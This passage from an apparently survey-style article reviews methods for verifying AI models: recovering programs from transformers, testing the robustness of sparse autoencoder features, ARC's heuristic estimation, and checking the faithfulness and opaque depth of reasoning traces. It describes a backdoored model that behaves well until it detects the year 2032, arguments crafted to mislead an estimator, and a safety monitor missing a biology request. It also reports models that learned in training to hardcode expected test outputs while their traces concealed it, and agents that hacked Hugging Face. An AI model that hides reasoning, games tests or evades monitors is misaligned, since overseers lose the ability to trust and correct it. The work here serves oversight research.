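RASP is a programming language designed for this kind of comparison, because its basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. Tan and colleagues describe a compiler called Tracr that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Decompiling trained weights into a RASP program is much harder, because nothing in training pushes the weights toward the arrangement a compiler would produce.

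Training a network to match a program takes some effort, even when the program is known. Tan and colleagues trained new transformers to follow compiled programs while keeping their weights closer to those of ordinary models. They tried this on 30 programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed their check.

Another approach, used by Friedman, Wettig and Chen in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), restricts a transformer's design so that it can be converted into a Python program after training. A third approach converts an existing model piece by piece. As Somani describes, Hayes, Li and Andreas wrote programs that approximate the attention patterns of GPT-2 models and could replace many attention heads with a moderate loss of quality. They judged the programs by average similarity and overall performance, which doesn't show that a converted model will give the same answer as the original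 on any particular prompt.

To stand in for the network, a recovered program must give the same output as the network on every input in some set D. Anything proved about the program's outputs on D then also holds for the network. If the outputs match only to within some tolerance, a property carries over only if the program satisfies it by a margin large enough to cover the difference. The program doesn't have to work the same way internally as the network, unless people also want to use it to predict what happens after they change the network's weights or remove a part.

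A program can match a circuit on every example tested and still differ from it on other inputs. In another experiment, Somani trained a small network to imitate a circuit for tracking quotes, then wrote a program that matched all the examples. The solver found a counterexample, an input with a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program chose a double quote, while both the circuit and its imitation chose a single one. For brackets, the solver proved that a similar program matched the imitation on every input in its domain. That proof applies to the original circuit only where the circuit and its imitation agree.

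If language models are to cooperate as FairBots do, a recovered program could supply the missing line of code, but someone would still have to prove that the network always follows it. Installing the rule as Somani did would make it part of the model, but someone would have to prove that no other part could override it.

### Features that change when the wording does

Individual neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, so even a correct circuit can be hard to understand. Researchers therefore train replacement networks to make the model's internal states easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an internal state from a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder has a similar structure but imitates one of the model's layers. People then label the features by the texts that activate them.

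The title of Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggests a proof that such interpretation is hopeless. The paper contains no impossibility theorem. It gives a sound method for bounding how far a replacement network can differ from the part of the model it imitates, over a box of internal states. If M is the model's layer and T its transcoder, the method finds a δ for which

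**every number in M(h) − T(h) lies between −δ and δ, for every h in the box.**

The same calculation gives each feature's lowest and highest possible strength within the box. A feature is certain to stay among the 20 strongest if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest strength.

Ladner and Althoff built the boxes by rewording sentences, running the model on each version and recording the range of every number in its internal state. They then searched each box for the point at which the top 20 features changed most. When the rewording replaced a single word with a synonym, only 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained in the worst layer for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, and about 16 remained for its transcoder. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 2 remained for the autoencoder.

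In the most striking example, a sentence asks how "someone" could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the alternative wording says "somebody". At the worst point in the box, all four biology-related features dropped out of the eight strongest, so a safety monitor that relied on them might miss the request. But the search found this point, and like the counterexamples in the safeNLP boxes, it may not match any real sentence.

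A change in the features might also reflect a real change in the model. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the sentences with one synonym substituted, so a faithful description of its internal state should sometimes change too. The bound on δ matters more than the stability of the features because a replacement network whose features never changed would provide no information about the model.

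The bounds on δ were poor in the later layers of all the models, which had up to 2.6 billion parameters. Looseness explains only part of this, because the searches also found internal states with large errors. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to keep these errors small reduced the typical bound by about 90%, but the method could still guarantee only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features.

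None of this refutes the proofs by Hadad and colleagues or by Somani, because neither relies on a replacement network. Hadad and colleagues use the network's own components, and Somani's program heads are part of the modified model. The results are closer to Somani's experiment with an imitation of a circuit, where an error in the imitation could make a correct proof irrelevant to the original circuit.

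They could matter much more for larger models, where researchers often trace circuits through replacement networks because the original components are too hard to read. A proof about such a circuit would also require a proof that the replacement networks match the model. This second proof would have to cover all the layers together, since an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

Ladner and Althoff propose to do this for one block of layers at a time, by proving that every possible output of each block lies inside the box assumed for the next. They haven't proved this yet. For the GPT-2 layer they studied most closely, the box is about five times too small.

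## Estimates from structure where proof is too long

Worst-case bounds get loose because small errors accumulate and nobody has a short argument that they cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, responds by giving up certainty. Its researchers still reason from a network's weights, but they aim for a good estimate of its average behaviour.

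Testing also gives estimates, which are good for common behaviour but poor for rare behaviour. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18, and random testing would need about 10^18 runs to measure it. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them, using about 3 million runs in total.

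### The presumption of independence

Number theorists have long made estimates of this kind. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. If the two events were independent, it would be about 1/(ln N)², which would give about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. But the events are related. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

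The rule is to treat two quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related, and then to correct the estimate, sometimes drastically. For x and x + 1, the same first step gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues call such estimates defeasible, meaning that a new argument can overturn them. An estimated probability doesn't include the risk that this will happen. For example, the simplest estimate gives probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none.

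The same steps work for neurons. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. One neuron computes ReLU(x + y) and another computes ReLU(x + z). The sums are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and each neuron has a mean output of 1. To estimate the mean of their product:

1. Multiply the separate means, which gives 1 × 1 = 1.
2. Notice that both neurons read x. Their covariance, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together, is therefore the variance of x, or 1/4.
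3. Add the covariance to the product of the means, which gives 1.25.

Running all eight inputs confirms that the mean is 1.25. If the second neuron computed ReLU(1 − x + z) instead, its mean would still be 1 and step 1 would give the same estimate. But the covariance would be −1/4, and the true mean would be 0.75.

### What a good estimator would have to do

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess at the expression's value, written G(Y | Π). A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, but the estimator always returns a number, even when given no arguments. It has to accept several arguments at once because any one of them might need correcting.

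Christiano and colleagues propose six conditions for such a program:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y.
- Proofs count. If somebody can prove that Y is at least 0, some argument keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
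- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates.

Some plausible methods fail to satisfy these requirements. One such method is to guess the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower limits. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything else about them. The method then estimates 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0.

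Treating every step of a computation as independent can also give wrong estimates. For a small logic circuit with three inputs, this method estimates that the output is 1 with probability 30/64, but the true probability is 2/8. Two parts of the circuit share an input, so they agree more often than the method assumes. Christiano and colleagues also tried a method that accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. They knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, two of which they could state only informally.

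Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, the natural guess is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. The sixth digit of √101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. After all twenty digits it is 78. An estimator that could tell in advance that the first calculation would raise its estimate should have started with a higher one. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it, this gives the condition

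**G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).**

The law of iterated expectations in probability theory has the same form. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates not help predict its error either.

An estimator could meet the condition just by having a special rule for expressions that contain its own estimates. The 2024 paper therefore also considers a more objective standard, under which the errors must average out over a known collection of problems and be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. Christiano and colleagues show that computing a linear estimator of this kind for products of normally distributed quantities is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. They conjecture that the task is intractable for estimators of any form. Estimators that meet the standard approximately are easier to compute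 under some assumptions, but the general case is open, and a general-purpose heuristic estimator is still hypothetical.

### Carrying statistics through a network

Cumulant propagation is a more limited method that people can already run. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how a set of quantities varies. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe relationships that involve more quantities at once or higher powers of one quantity, and they are all zero for a normal distribution. The method tracks cumulants up to some order K and never runs the network on an input:

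1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. If these are independent and standard normal, each has variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. When a layer multiplies by its weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step is exact.
3. When a layer applies a function such as ReLU, calculate the new cumulants with a formula that leaves out small terms.
4. After the last layer, return the mean.

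For example, a first-layer unit with weights 3 and 4 receives a total with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. When ReLU is applied to a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean of the result is σ/√(2π), so we can calculate from the weights that the unit's mean output is about 1.99.

The method is only approximate from the second layer on, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so can't be normally distributed. But each unit in a wide network sums many of these outputs, and if the weights are random, the sum is close to normal. The terms the method neglects therefore get smaller as the network gets wider.

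### The conjecture that structure can match sampling

In 2025, Neyman and colleagues set out a general goal for such methods in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. If a network's average output is estimated by running it on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to their "matching sampling principle", every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation's length can be at most proportional to the number of weights in the network.

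The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, its estimates must never rely on unexamined behaviour resembling examined behaviour. Suppose a network reads n bits, the default estimate of its mean output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the mean as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it has checked only 100 of the 2^n inputs. It could return 1 only if given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

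It is surprising that a mechanistic estimator might keep up with sampling, because this rule seems to throw away useful evidence. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits for which the default estimate is 0.5 and the true mean is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. The argument is that if the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must account for it. Perhaps several parts reuse the same inputs, like the two neurons above, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that figure, but an estimator can use the fact that only ten bits matter to check all the combinations.

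The explanation could also defeat the purpose by stating the answer. To prevent this, the full version of the principle adds a second network input, chosen at random. The goal is then to estimate the mean output given that input, so the explanation must help with many different cases.

ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues began with a person working out what a small transformer does, whereas ARC would have an algorithm track the network's training and build the explanation alongside it. If this took as much computation as the training, it would double the total.

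The principle is still a conjecture. If it is true, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### A proof for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for one case, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, as they would be before training starts. The task is to estimate the mean output of one such network over normally distributed inputs, given its weights.

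Let n be the number of units in each layer and ε the typical error to aim for. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², since it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same accuracy in time proportional to n/ε² if ε is at most about 1/n. So at a width of 1,000 units, cumulant propagation should be roughly a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors that could be large.

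The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. It also bounds the error only on average over the random weights. A particular network could have a much larger error, and the theorem gives no way to identify such a network.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion random samples per network to find the true means. At a width of 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling, though the theorem implies that they would outperform it in wide enough networks. These comparisons don't translate directly into running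 time, because a small share of the operations takes most of the time in the current software. The Alignment Research Center has announced a public contest to improve the algorithms.

The results for rare events are probably the most relevant to safety. In this test, the last step of the network returned 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output was the probability of a rare event. Wu and colleagues gave the method about as many operations as 5,695 samples would need. Its relative error stayed below 30% even for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. That many samples would nearly always miss such an event, and on average their estimate would be worse than guessing 0.

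### What happens after training

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its safety has no practical importance. Training is also likely to create the kinds of relationships that cumulant propagation leaves out.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They estimated the error from the weights of both networks, rather than measuring it on samples, and adjusted the smaller network to reduce the estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have got worse as the smaller network's weights became less random. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues had used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, so the approach can be useful after training begins. But the 2026 theorem doesn't cover trained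 networks, and Wu and colleagues name trained MLPs as a key open problem.

ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Tracking low-order cumulants isn't enough for these networks, because the trained weights can make the high-order ones large. ARC's method therefore includes the information needed to calculate the high-order cumulants in the explanation. The method then has to approximate an infinite sum, which ARC could do by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

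For language models, the closest evidence comes from work by Wu and Hilton in 2025 on estimating the probability of very rare outputs. *Low probability estimation*, an account of Hilton's research, describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers. Quadratic logit decomposition, a method that used the models' internal values, did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which treats the model as a black box, did better than both. Importance sampling favours inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then gives each a smaller weight in the average to correct for this. Hilton's team then turned to random MLPs, where theory is easier.

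### Could a model be shaped to mislead the estimator?

Hilton's main reason for looking inside the model is that it might be deceptive. For example, a model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032, and tests that don't imitate that year would miss the change. But an estimate has no guarantee, and it may fail on this kind of model. The method assumes by default that parts of the network are unrelated, so if harmful behaviour depends on a relationship that isn't included in any argument, the estimate will probably be too low.

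Even correct arguments can mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone searching for misleading arguments would usually find some.

Cryptography makes the problem worse. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its text than from running it. Someone could scramble a network's weights the same way. This would obstruct proofs too, but a failed search for a proof gives no false reassurance, while an estimator would still return a number that may be falsely reassuring.

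*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal view by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, offers two replies to this. The first is to watch the training process and record each structure as it enters the weights, before anything can hide it. The second is to divide the model into pieces that can't "conspire", since many neurons together can be deceptive even though a single neuron can't. Each piece therefore has to be simple and, as far as anyone can tell, uncorrelated with the others. The ban on generalising from observed behaviour applies to the pieces as well as the whole model, so good behaviour in tests would never count as evidence about untested cases.

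This is a reasonable answer to the cryptographic problem, because the scrambling works only against someone who sees just the finished program, but it is still a plan. The author says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The method also has to deal with realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which no formula describes. The author would accept ordinary sampling for these, because nothing has optimised the world's data to fool people, as training may have done with the model's weights.

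Watching the training also helps only those with access to it. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check that an explanation is true, so a false explanation could produce a false estimate, whereas in the compact proofs it could only weaken the bound. This matters little to a developer who records its own model's training, but a great deal if two companies' AI systems try to predict each other, because each would depend on the other side's account of how training went.

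### Cooperating on the strength of an estimate

Logical induction, an earlier theory of graded belief, offers one starting point for programs like FairBot to act on estimates when proofs are too long. Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues introduced it in 2016. A program assigns every sentence of arithmetic a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. The prices change from day to day as a slow process proves more theorems. Levine states the defining condition: no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks a bounded amount can make unlimited profits at these prices. One of the sentences of arithmetic could express "the opponent cooperates", and a program could act on its price before any proof exists.

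Logical inductors learn from experience. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor wouldn't raise its probability that there are infinitely many twin primes when given the heuristic argument for it. It would first have to observe that such arguments had predicted well. The condition on traders also allows bad prices on any particular day, which is a weakness when the programs play a game only once.

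A more basic difficulty arises if a program cooperates whenever it assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to its opponent's cooperation. Two copies might both assign high probabilities and cooperate, or both assign low ones and defect, and either outcome is consistent. For FairBots, Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection, but its proof uses the rule that if "P implies Q" and P are both provable, so is Q. This rule fails for a probability threshold of 0.9, because if "P implies Q" and P each have probability 0.9, Q may have a probability of only 0.8.

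Payor's lemma doesn't need that rule, so the proposed probabilistic version from the second section looks more promising here. In this version, □x means "x has a probability of at least 0.9". The lemma's short proof still works if the programs' theory can establish that anything it proves has a probability of at least 0.9, and that y is at least as probable as x whenever x provably implies y. A heuristic estimator that met ARC's conditions on linearity and proofs would assign probabilities with both properties once it received the relevant proofs.

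To apply the lemma, let x be the statement that both programs cooperate. Each program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to "if □x, then x". By the lemma, two such programs cooperate with each other.

But the same rule can make a program cooperate with DefectBot. A program that reads DefectBot's code will assign x a probability close to 0. If it also has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, it will be almost certain that □x is false, and therefore that "if □x, then x" is true. So it cooperates and gets 0 points. Payor's original rule has the same quirk, but Gödel's theorem makes it harmless in that case, whereas no such theorem prevents a program from being confident that it lacks confidence in x.

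An obvious repair is to also require that the opponent's cooperation have a probability of at least 0.9. This protects the program against DefectBot. But two copies of the repaired program could again assign low probabilities to each other's cooperation and both defect. Ruling that out would require a version of Löb's theorem for probabilities.

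## What can be proved from a reasoning trace

A model's reasoning trace is far easier to read than its weights, and safety researchers already rely on such traces. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine points out that the researchers who investigated the attack read transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to carry it out.

Somebody who calls a trace "correct" could mean that its steps are valid, that it produced the answer, or that the model will reason the same way on other questions. Suppose a prompt asks for 14 × 6 and includes a note that the answer is 84. The model writes:

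1. 14 = 10 + 4.
2. 10 × 6 = 60.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.
4. 60 + 24 = 84, so the answer is 84.

Every step is valid, but the model may have copied the answer from the note without using its own sums. Changing the note to 94 could test this. If the model writes the same sums and then answers 94, the note determined the answer. Conversely, if a model writes 4 × 6 = 26 and answers 86, the trace is invalid but probably produced the answer.

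Even if a trace is valid and produced the answer, it covers only one run. The model might multiply correctly in this run but copy the note when the numbers have five digits. The same limit applies to cooperation between language models. If a model checks its opponent's proof in its trace, a program can confirm the steps, but not that the conclusion determines the model's move or that the model will do the same for every valid proof.

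### Translating a trace so that a program can check it

Validity is the easiest of these claims to check. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate traces into a small formal language with four types of step:

- **COMPUTE** does a calculation and updates one or more variables.
- **ASSUME** brings in something from the question.
- **DEDUCE** draws a conclusion by a named rule, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". A catch-all rule covers deductions that fit none of the others.
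- **CONCLUDE** gives the final answer.

Each step also lists the facts and earlier steps it relies on. The whole process works like this:

1. A language model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the trace, because it might then leave out a constraint that the trace violates.
2. A language model translates the trace into the formal language.
3. A program checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, redoes the calculations, and tests every constraint that has a formula.
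4. A language model judges the rest, including whether each deduction and the final answer follow.
5. If a check fails, the original model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

In the example, the third line of the trace would become an instruction to set a variable to 4 × 6. If the trace gave 26, the program would calculate 24 and report the mismatch.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which also did the translating and judging. Chain-of-Verification is an earlier method in which a model writes questions to check its own draft.

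| Test | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (30 problems) | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Planning a robot's route (300 tasks) | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

The gain in mathematics amounts to two problems. The gain in planning is much more convincing, which makes sense because a robot's position and the obstacles are easy to express as formulas. VeryTrace did no better than the simpler method on family relationships, where few of the checks could be mechanical. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with a language model's judgements, success on the largest planning tasks fell from 82% to 77%.

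Llama 3.3 improved from one correct answer in mathematics to eight. But the stronger Qwen model checked its work, so some of the improvement may have come from Qwen's feedback.

These scores show that checking and retrying helps, but they don't measure how reliable an accepted trace is. Zhong and colleagues tested this separately on school mathematics problems. VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the traces that contained an error and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. About one in ten accepted traces contained an error, so the verifier isn't sound in the sense defined in the first section.

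### The translation stays outside the proof

A proof assistant can check each deduction without relying on a language model's judgement. Zhong and colleagues mention Safe, a 2025 system that translates mathematical reasoning into Lean and verifies it afterwards. Acceptance by Lean's kernel guarantees much more than VeryTrace does, but it requires a complete formal statement and proof of each step. Zhong and colleagues consider this impractical for many problems whose constraints are stated in ordinary language. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that a step is wrong.

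Neither system proves that the formal version means the same as the original text. Suppose a trace contains the false claim that 7 divided by 2 is 3. Lean's whole-number division rounds down, so 7 / 2 = 3 has a very short proof if the translator treats the numbers as whole. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would be of a different claim from the one in the trace.

Nobody can rule out such mistakes with a proof, because the English sentence has no exact definition to compare with the formal one. Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to rate the translations of 400 planning traces from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when VeryTrace reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it didn't, a difference too small to identify the bad translations. A model could avoid part of the problem by writing its steps in Lean from the start, but somebody would still have to translate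 the question.

### Two paths from the prompt to the answer

A perfect translation would establish only validity. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, study whether the trace produced the answer. Information can travel from the prompt to the trace and then to the answer, or directly from the prompt to the answer. In the example, a model that copies the note uses the direct path. Jia and colleagues require three properties of a faithful trace:

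- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough information to predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** for somebody who has read the trace, the prompt adds nothing that helps predict the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

If P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer, sufficiency means that the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low. Jia and colleagues estimate this entropy with a separate language model. Completeness means that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to 0. The trace in the example fails the completeness test if the model copies the note, because changing the note changes the answer but not the sums.

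They measure the other two properties mainly with gradients. A gradient shows how much the probability of the model's answer responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token. If these responses add up to 2 for the prompt's tokens, 6 for the trace's and 2 for the answer's, the prompt's share is 20% and the trace's is 60%. A low share for the prompt suggests completeness, and a high share for the trace suggests necessity.

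To test the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. Another measure of necessity, which compares the model's predictions before and after blocking the answer's access to the trace, gave the opposite ranking. This is fairly weak support for the entropy and gradient measures, since a random measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

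### Training models to use their traces

Jia and colleagues also tried to make traces more faithful during reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Their four methods leave the rewards unchanged and alter only how the algorithm adjusts the weights. The most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the adjustment.

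In one experiment, arithmetic problems came with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training made a small Gemma 3 model follow wrong guesses increasingly often, usually without mentioning them. All four methods made the traces mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model better at ignoring wrong guesses.

In another experiment, models had to repair programs and earned rewards for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing the expected outputs into the programs. Their programs passed only about a third of the hidden tests, whichever training method Jia and colleagues used. The traces almost never revealed the cheating after ordinary training, but they usually did after training with CoT Gradient.

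A third experiment comes closest to testing whether a model will behave similarly elsewhere. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without any hints, then tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints. CoT Gradient didn't make the model less likely to follow the hints. But when the model did follow one, about 90% of its traces reflected the hint at least implicitly, whereas ordinary training made such traces less common over time. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test other kinds of shortcut.

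Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. One reason is that gradients measure only the effects of tiny changes, so a gradient taken at x = 0.5 would miss the ReLU(x − 0.9) unit from the section on circuits.

Developers could use the software around a model to guarantee that the prompt affects the answer only through the text of the reasoning trace. The software would let the model write a trace, then start a fresh run that receives only that text and gives the answer. The guarantee would hold if the software was correct. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt within a single run guarantees less, because the model's internal states for the trace can still carry information from the prompt. Even with a fresh run, the guarantee wouldn't establish that the steps in the trace mattered, because the model could copy an answer stated at the end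 of the trace and ignore the steps before it.

### Comparing traces with internal states

The other way to study causation is to look inside the model as it writes the trace. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a matrix to estimate which words an internal state makes a model likely to write. Their system, VERITAS, divides each trace into five stages and measures, for each stage and layer, how closely the internal states match words typical of faithful traces. A simple classifier then predicts whether the trace is faithful.

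Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS scored 74.9% with Qwen3 and 73.7% with Llama 3.1. Language models that read only the text averaged about 58% and 50%. On biomedical questions, VERITAS scored only 64% and 62%.

The traces came from a range of models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Wang and colleagues recorded the internal states of Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 as it processed them. For many traces, the classifier therefore examined how one model reads another's reasoning, not the computation that produced the answer, so the scores don't quite measure what the method's description suggests. The internal states may still contain useful clues, but they can't show directly what caused the original answer.

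In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 3-4B judge whether requests for music playlists were safe. They found a direction in the model's internal states that separates unsafe requests from safe ones, then inserted a flawed step halfway through each of the model's reasoning traces. In "hard" cases, where such errors tended to change the outcome, the internal states shifted along this direction and stayed shifted for several steps. In "easy" cases the effect soon faded, which suggests that the trace had little influence on the model's judgement.

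Changing a trace gives better evidence about causes than classifying it, but only for the changes tested. All these methods for studying causation produce measurements rather than proofs.

### What a transformer can't do in a single pass

One kind of theorem links a model's architecture to its trace. A standard transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. It can process many tokens in parallel, but it can do only a limited number of steps one after another. To do more, it has to write a token and read it back at the first layer.

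The theorem uses a class of circuits called TC⁰. These have a fixed number of layers, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses earlier work to show that circuits of this class can approximate any transformer of fixed depth, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the input grows. In a single pass, such a transformer can therefore do little that these circuits can't.

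For example, a prompt could list the roads between some towns and ask whether one can drive from the first town to the last. The obvious method follows roads from town to town, which can take as many steps as there are towns. Complexity theorists generally believe, but haven't proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in the class L, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If they are right, TC⁰ circuits can't solve the road problem for maps of every size, and neither can a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size in one pass.

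With a trace, the model can write down each town it reaches and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) supports this with theory and experiments on transformers with few layers.

The result covers inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't show at what size a particular model fails. It also doesn't apply to every task that people do step by step. TC⁰ circuits can multiply numbers of any length, so the result doesn't imply that a model must write out the working for 14 × 6 or for a much longer multiplication.

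Even when the theorem applies, it does not depend on what the tokens mean, so a trace in an invented notation could carry the same intermediate results as one in English. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) attributes the readability of traces to training on human text, which teaches models to use words as people do. Later training can weaken this tendency.

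The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trace is honest or complete. Copying a note takes very few steps, so a model can do it without writing about it. The same may be true of deciding to deceive somebody, even if the deception itself requires a long plan.

### How much can happen between readable tokens?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the largest number of steps it can perform in sequence without passing through something readable. They represent the computation as a circuit of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, taking the larger of two numbers, or applying ReLU to a number. The depth is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

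The small network from the first section, which returns the larger of two numbers, shows how the calculation works. Each unit takes three steps to multiply its inputs by weights, add the two results and apply ReLU. The output takes one step to multiply three values by weights and two more to add them, which gives a depth of 6. But the whole network computes a maximum, which the definition allows as a single operation, so its true depth is 1.

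Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth instead. The bounds are 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one, both at their maximum text lengths. A program they released calculates bounds in seconds, but these are about 28% higher.

Other architectures can have much greater opaque depth. In continuous latent reasoning, a model feeds an internal state rather than a token back to its first layer. A thousand such steps multiply this depth by about a thousand. If a model can also store unreadable states in a memory that lasts from one query to the next, its depth has no fixed limit.

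These bounds are guarantees, but they depend on a decision about what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

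- The model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text or code.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that initial training, apart from a few special markers.
- Nobody has changed the model to treat these tokens as a different type of data.

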